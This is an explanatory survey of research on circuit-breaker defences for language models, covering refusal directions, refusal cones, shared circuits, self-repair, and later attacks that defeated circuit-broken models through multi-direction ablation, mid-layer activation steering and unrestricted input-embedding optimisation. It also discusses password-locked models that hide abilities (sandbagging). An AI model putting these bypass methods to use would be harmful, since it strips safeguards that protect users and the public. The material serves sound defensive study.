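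Zou and colleagues compared this cosine loss with alternatives. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge, and a version that drew a new random target at every step left an average attack success rate of 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss left a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but it did more damage to the model's conversational ability, which scored 7.1 out of 10, against 7.5 with the cosine loss.

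### Why removing the refusal direction need not defeat it

After circuit breaking, Llama-3 still refuses harmful requests. If it begins a harmful answer anyway, a second safeguard diverts its activations from those that would continue it.

If an attacker ablates the refusal direction, the model stops refusing and starts to answer. Its output then resembles the harmful answers in the training set, so the adapters push its activations at layers 10 and 20 away from those the original model would have had. Later layers can't use the resulting vectors, and the text becomes incoherent. In the example, ablation along r = (1, 0) turns the rerouted activation (4, −3) into (0, −3). An undefended model under the same attack would have had (0, 4), so the attacker would also have to undo the rerouting to get a usable answer.

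The protection could still fail if both safeguards depend on the same component. The adapters must pick out harmful text, and the loss does not prevent them from learning to do so from the component that the attacker deletes. If they did, one ablation would disable both safeguards.

Zou and colleagues measured activations in a few examples to see when the derailing happens. In one, they gave a circuit-broken Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onward, its activations departed sharply from the original model's while it was still reading those words. In another example, on Mistral-7B, they disguised the spelling of the key word, and the activations changed only after the model had started writing. They describe this second pattern as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and then turning to meaningless text before revealing anything useful.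 In most of the examples, the activation vectors also grew much longer, although the loss does not require this.

### The argument that the defence does not depend on the attack

Developers often defend a model by training it on known attacks, a method called adversarial training, and then find that a new attack works. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breaking avoids this problem because the activations that produce a harmful output are the same whichever attack is used, so a defence that disrupts them is "attack-agnostic". The developer only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than anticipate every input that could cause harm.

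They add that a language model writes its answer in many steps. An attack has to keep working through all of them, and the defence has another chance to stop it at each step.

The argument assumes that a model's activations during a harmful answer resemble those in the training set. This is plausible for attacks that use only text, because the attacker can influence the activations only through the model's own processing, and a model writing a given harmful answer probably has similar activations whichever prompt led to it. An attacker who uses steering changes the activations directly. The resulting activations may be unlike any the adapters were trained on, so the adapters are not guaranteed to reroute them. The many-steps argument is also weaker here, because an attacker can apply steering at every token.

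The developer's training data must also cover the kinds of harm that the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues tested this by dividing their training data into six categories of harm, training a separate model on each and testing every model on all six. Each Llama-3 model resisted requests from its own category well, and its resistance to the others depended largely on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral-7B was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

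### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested their circuit-breaking method, representation rerouting (RR), on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with harmful requests from HarmBench. They used HarmBench's classifier as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand. One attack steered the model's activations while it generated its response. RR cut this attack's success rate from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.7% to 6.2% on Mistral-7B.

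These were strong results at the time, especially against an attack that had worked on more than nine in ten requests to the undefended Llama-3. According to the appendix, Zou and colleagues found the attack direction by a standard procedure, in which they recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, took the difference within each pair, and extracted the main direction of those differences at each layer. The description suggests that they repeated this on each model, including the defended ones. However, they give a single attack strength for each model family, and they do not report re-tuning the strength, the choice of layers or the direction once the defence was in place. The test therefore shows that RR resists a standard steering attack, but not whether it would resist an attack designed against it.

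The attack added a vector, and Zou and colleagues did not test directional ablation or abliteration. In 2024, the claim that rerouting is still effective without the refusal direction was therefore an inference from how the method works.

The steering attack was one of ten conditions. The table gives attack success rates for six of them and the average over all ten.

| Condition | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B with RR |
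|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt by trial and error | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the opening words of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker optimises the vectors that enter the first layer | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
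| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Of the ten attacks on Llama-3 with RR, the two that bypass text and alter the model's internal vectors succeeded most often. The attack on the vectors that enter the first layer, which runs an optimisation for each request, did slightly better than steering. On Mistral-7B, the most successful attack used ordinary prompts.

Zou and colleagues call these attacks unseen, meaning that RR training did not include them. However, they used ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the training settings.

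A comparison with adversarial training supports their argument about generalisation. They tested R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B that the creators of HarmBench had trained against the optimised-suffix attack. Several of those creators also worked on circuit breakers. Under that attack, R2D2 complied with 7.8% of requests, compared with 11.2% for the RR model. But under steering it complied with 30.7%, compared with 6.2% for RR, and its average over the ten conditions was 31.7%. R2D2's training also differed from that of the standard Mistral chat model in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the defence.

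RR also helped in two other settings. When attackers altered the images given to a multimodal model, RR lowered compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3%. When they forced Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with a function call that would carry out the harmful request, RR lowered compliance from 82% to 14%. Neither attack changes activations directly, but both results fit the claim that how an attacker elicits a harmful output matters less than the output itself.

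Zou and colleagues also built a model called Cygnet from Llama-3-8B, using circuit breakers together with other methods that control activations. Steering never succeeded against it, and the attack on the vectors entering the first layer succeeded 7.9% of the time. Because of the other methods, these results can't be credited to RR alone.

### What it cost in capability

RR did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, Mistral-7B fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3-8B from 8.05 to 8.00. R2D2, by comparison, scored 6.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral-7B and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3-8B. The largest drop on a single test was about two points, on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages.

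Over-refusal rose more noticeably. Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4 and counted both ordinary refusals and garbled replies. The combined rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. They point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests. The increase was much larger on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts, where *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent check of the released models, found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%.

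Zou and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in December 2024. They say it addresses single-turn conversations and attacks that try to elicit content a model should never produce.

### Watching activations instead of changing them

The same paper tests a variant that leaves the model unchanged and monitors its activations with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether the model is producing harmful text. If the probe's score for any token in the answer exceeds a threshold, the system stops the model and returns a refusal message.

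Zou and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the datasets they had used for RR. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, w · h + b, which measures how far the activation extends along one direction. The other probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers, which can draw a more complicated boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The probes read layer 16 in Mistral-7B and the last layer in Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that the probes stopped about as many harmless conversations as RR did.

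| Average attack success rate over five conditions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With RR | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The neural-network probe came fairly close to RR, and on Mistral-7B it did slightly better against the attack on the vectors entering the first layer (13.0% versus 15.7%). This suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking the model's internal state at every token of an answer, whether the system then scrambles that state or stops answering.

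However, the probes had an easier test than RR because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to fool them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks can in general defeat probes easily. A linear probe is especially easy to target because an attacker who learns w knows which direction to avoid. The five conditions also left out steering, so the results don't show whether a probe still works when an attacker changes the activations it reads.

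Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe together with RR. A company that hosts its own model could do that, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe.

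## Why one behaviour can be reached along several directions

Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each model that switches refusal off, but left open whether others would work too. If others do, an attacker who finds one direction defended can try another. How much that helps the attacker depends on how many directions control refusal and how many internal routes lead to harmful text, two numbers that are easy to confuse.

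A defence that relies on refusal works as long as one safeguard strong enough to stop the answer survives. An attacker must disable every such safeguard, so having several can help the defender. A circuit breaker, however, has to derail the model on every route to a usable harmful answer. If its training covers nine routes out of ten, the attacker can use the tenth, so additional routes make the model harder to defend.

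### Refusal cones

The difference in means gives a single direction for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions that met three conditions. Ablating the direction had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it had to leave answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimised directions worked about as well as ablating the difference in means. On Llama-3 8B, for example, the attack success rate was 80.3% with the optimised direction and 79.7% with the difference in means, compared with 2.9% for the unattacked model.

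They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N. The cone they span is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative, and it includes the direction (0.6, 0.8). Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction pushes the model toward complying. Wollschläger and colleagues call the region a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions that an attacker could use.

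Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but as the dimension increased, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, effectiveness declined more slowly in the larger models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest one. This is plausible, but they compared only four models from one family. On Gemma-2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at dimension five. When they tried several directions on each request and kept the best result, success rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off.

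Four or five dimensions is very few in a space of thousands, so most directions are not refusal directions. The true number could be higher, because the search optimised every direction toward the same target answers. Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out other regions that control refusal.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The vectors that span a cone are perpendicular, but they don't necessarily control separate mechanisms. If r and v are two of these vectors, then r · v = 0, and removing an activation's component along v leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer. However, the next layer computes its output from the whole activation, and part of that layer may take input along v and produce output along r. Removing the component along v can then change the component along r in later layers.

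Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12), with r = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), and the next layer adds half of the second number to the first. Without an attack, the result is (5, 4, 12). If the attacker ablates v before this layer, the layer receives (3, 0, 12) and adds nothing. The component along r is then 3 instead of 5, even though the attacker ablated only v.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each direction separately while the model read harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Counting perpendicular directions can therefore overstate the number of separate mechanisms.

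They proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. In the example, the cosine with r is 0.37 without the attack and 0.24 with it, so r and v fail. The optimiser penalised changes in the cosine but didn't force them to zero, and it excluded the last tenth of the layers, so the directions it found are only approximately independent.

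The search found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any of them worked better than ablating a random direction, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the one before. On Gemma-2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the success rate, and ablating four worked better than ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal has separable parts, although each part gives an attacker less control than the difference in means does.

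Prompts can affect these parts too. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

### When several signals make refusal more robust

Ablating just one direction from the cone is often enough to stop refusal. A model with working backups would go on refusing, so the cone result doesn't show that refusal has many backups.

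Both can be true of a model with several signals. Suppose a model adds three signals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 1.3, and refuses when the total reaches a threshold.

| Refusal threshold | Total after losing one signal | Total after losing two | What the attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 or 0.9: complies | 0.4 or 0.5: complies | Any one signal |
| 0.6 | 0.8 or 0.9: refuses | 0.4 or 0.5: complies | Any two signals |
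| 0.3 | 0.8 or 0.9: refuses | 0.4 or 0.5: refuses | All three signals |

The signals are the same in every row. Each extra signal gives the attacker another way to stop refusal when the threshold is 1.0, but another signal to suppress when it is 0.3. Robustness depends on whether the signals that remain after an attack are enough to trigger refusal, so the number of refusal directions doesn't by itself show how robust a model is.

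The cone results look more like the top row. The independent directions on Gemma-2 2B are closer to the middle row, since removing more of them made the attack work on more requests. The comparison is loose because real models don't simply add three numbers, but it also shows that redundancy can make a model refuse harmless requests. The model answers a harmless request with a total of 0.35 when the threshold is 1.0, but refuses it when the threshold is 0.3. Some later defences instead train the model to refuse even when part of its refusal signal is missing.

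### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. These included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. On Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or ability.

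Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues tested 100 requests of each kind, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Under strong steering with any of the directions, Gemma-2 9B refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. For example, steering toward refusals of requests that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it was not a person.

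The similarity at full steering strength is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests across directions, though some non-safety directions took effect more gradually. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions, which barely changed Qwen 7B. When steered along it, the model refused 50% of harmful and 47% of harmless requests.

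Ablation is the more relevant test for an attacker who wants to stop refusals, and it showed much clearer differences between the directions. The table gives the share of originally refused requests that each model stopped refusing when one direction was ablated.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
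| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions from single categories mostly transferred poorly, but the mixed direction worked on all three models, so an attacker who samples widely enough may need only one direction. Mixing may help because averaging keeps what the directions share and cancels much of the rest. For example, if 11 unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with all the others, their average has a cosine of √((1 + 10 × 0.5)/11), or about 0.74, with each of them.

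Some of the low figures may be due to poor estimates of the directions. Each direction was estimated from only 32 prompts per group, and Wollschläger and colleagues reached 79.1% on Gemma-2 9B with an ordinary difference in means, though on a different set of requests. The categories may also share less than the geometry suggests, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of prompts from the same harmless pool.

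Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the category directions share. They found a small set of interpretable features that recurred across categories, and many others that appeared in only one or a few. Each direction could therefore be a different mixture of mostly the same features, which would explain why steering along them has such similar effects.

### A circuit that different directions share

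In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give the best evidence against treating each direction as a separate problem. They compared three ways of obtaining a refusal steering vector: taking the difference in means, training a vector to predict suitable answers, and training one to prefer refusing over complying or the reverse. On Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B, the cosine similarity between these vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42. They asked whether vectors pointing in such different directions act through different parts of the model.

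They treated the model above the steering layer as a graph of components and connections, much as Li, Davies and Nadeau did when they cut connections in GPT-2. For each connection, they estimated how much it contributed to the change that steering makes in the model's answer. The circuit consists of the connections that matter most. To check it, they steered the model but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. They then measured how much of the steering effect was left:

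faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the steered model's choice of next word minus the score of the unsteered model's choice. M is the whole steered model, C is the model with steering passing only through the circuit, and ∅ is the unsteered model. Suppose m is −2 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.8 with the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (4.8 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.85. A circuit's score is its average faithfulness over the positions in an answer where steering changed the chosen word, and a circuit counted as faithful if it scored at least 0.85.

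For the difference-in-means vector, a faithful circuit needed 900 of the 8,790 connections in Gemma-2 2B (about 10%), 11% of those in Llama-3.2 3B and 8% of those in Qwen3 8B. The connections outside the circuit accounted for almost none of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared the circuits for the three kinds of vector and found that about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. Because the few connections that weren't shared could still matter a lot, they also steered with one vector while letting its effect pass only through the circuit found for another. Most of the effect survived in every combination, while random circuits twice as large kept less than 10% of it.

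Different directions can act through the same circuit. Suppose a toy component takes the activation (x, y) and computes x + y. Subtracting 2 from x or 2 from y lowers its output by the same amount, although the two changes are perpendicular. A defender who protects only the x direction leaves the y direction open to attack. A defence placed at the component, or after it, would address both changes. If many refusal directions feed the same later circuit, a defender may be able to protect that circuit without finding every direction.

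The study also suggests where such a defence might go. Attention heads select which tokens to read and copy information from them. Freezing the selection of tokens reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore works mostly by changing the information that heads copy.

But Cheng and colleagues did not test a defence. All three vectors also acted at the same layer, on the same behaviour, in two fairly small models. Each node in the graph is a whole attention or MLP component, or part of an attention head, so two vectors could act through different neurons within the same node. The vectors are also more closely related than a cosine of 0.10 might suggest, because two random vectors in Llama-3.2 3B's 3,072-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.018. And an attacker with the weights can change activations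 after the shared circuit, which would bypass a defence inside it.

### Routes to harmful output

A shared circuit for steering refusal doesn't show that harmful answers also depend on shared components. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by zeroing weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that would be about 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

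The important weights were largely shared across topics. Deleting the weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect didn't depend on refusal. When Orgad and colleagues also removed refusal, the pruned models often wrote incoherent text in response to harmful requests, much as circuit-broken models do.

This is encouraging for circuit breaking because a defender may not need to find a separate route for every kind of harm, but it doesn't show that there is only one route. Orgad and colleagues note that their experiment shows the weights are necessary, not that they form the whole mechanism. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so the model could relearn how to produce it. In their main tests, they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, removed refusal by pruning, or did both, but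 they did not search for a new steering direction in the pruned model, as an attacker might.

They found that refusal could be traced to a few neighbouring layers, while the weights behind harmful answers were spread more widely. A defence at one layer may therefore protect the decision to refuse better than it prevents the writing of harmful text. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a narrower control point, a small set of neurons in the final layer that determines whether the model produces harmful content or a refusal. Even if that is right, several routes could lead to those neurons, and someone who has the weights can edit the neurons directly.

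### How training spreads or concentrates refusal

The method used to train refusal affects which of a model's components carry it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches a model to imitate example answers. The second adds written reasoning before each answer. The third, ORPO, trains the model to prefer good answers over rejected ones.

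The researchers measured a component's role by running the model on a harmful request but replacing that component's output with its output on a harmless one. A score of 1 means the swap moved the model all the way from refusing to complying, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative score means the component had been reducing refusal.

None of the three training methods spread refusal across components in every model. In Llama, SFT gave a large role to one attention head, which scored −0.33. Training with reasoning shifted the largest effect to a single MLP (+0.90), while ORPO spread the effects across several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly, with every tested component scoring between +0.24 and +0.47, but training with reasoning produced an uneven pattern. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

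Spreading refusal across components also didn't guarantee safety. Gemma had distributed refusal after both SFT and ORPO, but the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded 31.0% of the time against the SFT version and 0.0% against the ORPO version. Both versions also refused about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the version trained with reasoning. That fits the low-threshold example, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SFT made Llama and Qwen refuse about 60% of those requests without the same even distribution.

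Nguyen and colleagues did not ablate the refusal direction in these models, so their study doesn't show which method best resists the usual activation attack. In the closest test, they steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal. Its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly. The comparison between methods is also imperfect because ORPO used 11,179 training prompts and the other two used 20,000.

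### Self-repair

So far, the signals have been passive, so that removing one leaves the others as they were. Sometimes later components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and they used a small model to distinguish it from erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier signal. An input u sets a first component to x = u, and the output is

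y = x + f(x, u)

where f is what a later component adds. In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u, but becomes u if something changes x. With u = 3, the output is normally 3 + 0. If a researcher sets x to 0, the later component supplies 3 and the output stays the same. In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 with or without the intervention. In both cases, removing x appears to do nothing, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

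In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of correction in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, what a layer added to the residual stream tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just added. The average cosine similarity between the two additions was about −0.2, so if both were the same length, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs such large vectors. The correction may also slow an attacker who steers at one layer, but they did not test refusal or any defence.

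Nguyen and colleagues use the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a change to one, to explain why steering a single attention head toward refusal had little effect on Gemma after SFT. They inferred this from the similar scores of Gemma's components and did not measure whether the other heads changed in response. Ordinary redundancy would also explain the result, since the other heads may have kept doing what they were already doing.

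Prakash and colleagues (2026), whom Joad and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. Such features could restore some refusal after an attack, but Arditi's and later ablation results show that many released models comply anyway. When an attacker ablates the refusal direction at every layer, self-repair would have to work along another direction. The attacker can look for that direction too and remove several together, as researchers later did with a circuit-broken model.

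## How circuit-broken models fared against stronger internal attacks

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking against a steering attack at a single strength. Later researchers attacked the released models with several directions at once, with larger changes at the middle layers, and with unrestricted changes to the vectors that enter the first layer.

### Removing one direction and removing several

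Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, ran directional ablation on seven undefended models and on Zou and colleagues' circuit-broken Mistral-7B. They measured the directions separately on each model, so the attack on the circuit-broken model was tailored to it. They then sent each model 159 HarmBench requests and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The table gives attack success rates for the circuit-broken model and three of the undefended ones.

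| Directions removed | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.18% |
| One, difference in means | 5.03% | 0.00% | 15.09% | 38.93% |
| One, found by optimisation | 1.25% | 1.25% | 32.07% | 91.82% |
| Two | 16.35% | 7.50% | 82.38% | 93.08% |
| Three | 20.12% | 25.79% | 86.16% | 93.71% |
| Five | 25.79% | 54.72% | 86.16% | 95.60% |
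| Seven | 18.25% | 59.11% | 88.05% | 94.97% |

Removing one direction made the circuit-broken model comply with at most eight requests, while removing five made it comply with 41, or about a quarter of them. The best attack success rates on the undefended models ranged from 59% to 96%. A defence that withstands removal of the usual refusal direction can therefore still fail when several directions are removed together. Most of the directions for the circuit-broken model were similar to one another, and only a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

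A low attack success rate when one direction is removed is weak evidence of a good defence. Llama-2 7B had no circuit breaker, yet removing either direction alone succeeded on at most 1.25% of requests. (Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for that model.) When Piras and colleagues removed more directions, success on Llama-2 kept rising to 59%, while on the circuit-broken model it peaked at 26%.

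The drop from five directions to seven may not mean much, because with 159 requests a rate of 26% has a margin of sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. More directions also mean more combinations to try, and the search may have missed the best ones. Removing seven directions may also have damaged the model, but Piras and colleagues did not measure coherence. This is a serious gap because circuit breaking works by making harmful answers incoherent, and the classifier may have accepted some answers that were of little use to an attacker.

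The experiment also didn't test an undefended Mistral-7B, so it can't show how much of the resistance came from circuit breaking. That model would probably have scored high, since in Zou and colleagues' tests it complied with 57.8% of harmful requests even without an attack. Brugere and colleagues later compared RR models with their undefended versions under both kinds of ablation, and found that RR reduced harm sharply on one base model and hardly at all on two others.

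Piras and colleagues suggest that the difference in means did so badly here because the circuit-broken model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts were close together, which left little difference to measure. The harmful prompts' activations were also widely scattered, at an average distance of 17.11 from their centre. The attack cut that distance to 1.48 by removing two directions and to 0.73 by removing seven, yet most requests still failed. This may be because the activations were measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, whereas circuit breaking is meant to act mainly while the model writes a harmful answer.

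Text attacks did much worse than the ablation attack on the same model. Two methods succeeded 0.6% and 1.6% of the time, even though they searched for a new adversarial prompt for each request and the ablation attack used the same directions for every request.

### A stronger attack at the middle layers

The same research group soon improved on its earlier result. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 80.50% on the circuit-broken Mistral-7B, compared with 8.80% for ablating one difference-in-means direction.

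They argue that earlier attacks were weak partly because of the directions they used and partly because they didn't move the activations far enough. Ablation moves an activation only to the boundary between refusing and answering, where small disturbances can lead the model to do either. The 2026 attack moves it well past the boundary. If they are right, the 26% peak in the earlier experiment was due more to the limits of ablation than to the strength of the defence.

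The jump may come from how Zou and colleagues trained the model. The retain loss trains the adapters to leave activations on harmless text unchanged. If an attack makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for harmless text, the adapters may therefore leave them unchanged too. Nobody has tested this explanation on the circuit-broken model.

The 2026 study also defines success more strictly, counting an answer only if it fulfils the request, which rules out refusals and degenerate text. This partly addresses the concern about coherence, although the study still relies on a judge to recognise degenerate text. The result is the strongest evidence so far that an attacker who works only on activations can overcome circuit breaking, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model whose defence dates from 2024.

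### Results on other circuit-broken models

Other researchers have trained their own circuit-broken models, and their results vary a good deal.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, applied circuit breakers to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, measured the refusal direction again on the defended models, and removed it from the weights. He then scored how strongly each model still tended to refuse, with higher scores meaning more refusal. Circuit breaking did not protect refusal itself. Llama scored 5.54 with circuit breaking and 5.69 without it, while Gemma scored −16.02 with it and −16.01 without it.

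This is expected from RR's design, because rerouting is a second safeguard for when refusal has already failed. Truong's score measures refusal and not the harmful text that follows, so it can't show whether rerouting worked. His Gemma result may also be weak evidence about the method. Before the attack, the circuit-broken Gemma and the original both scored 56.2% on grade-school mathematics, and their MMLU scores differed by 0.01 points, so the training may have barely changed the model.

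Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, report that refusal-direction attacks transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, and that such attacks compromised a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B. If so, an attacker may not need to measure the direction on the defended model. They also found that circuit breaking lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.44% to 42.84%. Truong's circuit-broken Llama-3-8B lost nothing on the same kind of test (70.2% before, 70.8% after), and Zou and colleagues found only small losses on their own tests. The size of the loss evidently depends on how a developer trains the circuit breaker or how researchers run the test.

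The best result for circuit breaking comes from a study of hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions well only when the prompt contained a password. They then changed mid-layer activations to bring out the ability without the password, and measured how much of the gap they recovered:

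recovery = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% when unlocked, an intervention that raises its score to 50% recovers half the gap. On ordinary password-locked models, the intervention recovered 99% of the gap. When Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to the lock, the same kind of intervention recovered −11%, so the model did slightly worse than with no intervention. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

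The circuit-broken model still had the ability, which the researchers described as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's, and removing the adapter restored the ordinary lock. The researchers also tried a more elaborate change that made the locked model's activations closely match the unlocked ones, but it recovered no more than 2%. They think the model reroutes its activations for each token, so later layers undo a fixed change made earlier.

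These results are consistent with the 80.50% success rate on Mistral-7B. Recovering a correct answer to a science question is a different task from getting past refusal, and Le and colleagues claim only that the fixed changes they tested failed. Their results show that a model that resists one mid-layer attack may not resist another.

Their study also shows how much skipping a coherence check can inflate results. On a circuit-broken model that another team had released, the change appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer the model favoured, but 35% when they let the model write freely and required coherent text. The error in Piras and colleagues' 2025 experiment is probably smaller, because their judge read whole answers, but its size is unknown.

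### Unrestricted changes to the input

Input embeddings are the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Someone who types a prompt can use only the vectors the model stores for its tokens, but someone who runs the model can replace them with any numbers.

Zou and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on circuit-broken versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%, respectively. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that these figures were too low, because unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs normally succeed every time in other areas of machine learning. They improved the attack's search, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they then collected 20 responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any complied, the rate reached 100% for both models.

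Counting the best of 20 responses makes success much easier. If each response had an independent 14% chance of complying, at least one of 20 would comply about 95% of the time. The judge also has 20 chances to wrongly count a response as compliant. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 successful responses by hand and found one false positive, but other responses to the same request had complied. Among 20 responses marked as failures, they found three successes that the judge had missed. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who holds the weights and can therefore generate 20 answers and keep the best one. Even without this measure, the success rates were more than three times those first published.

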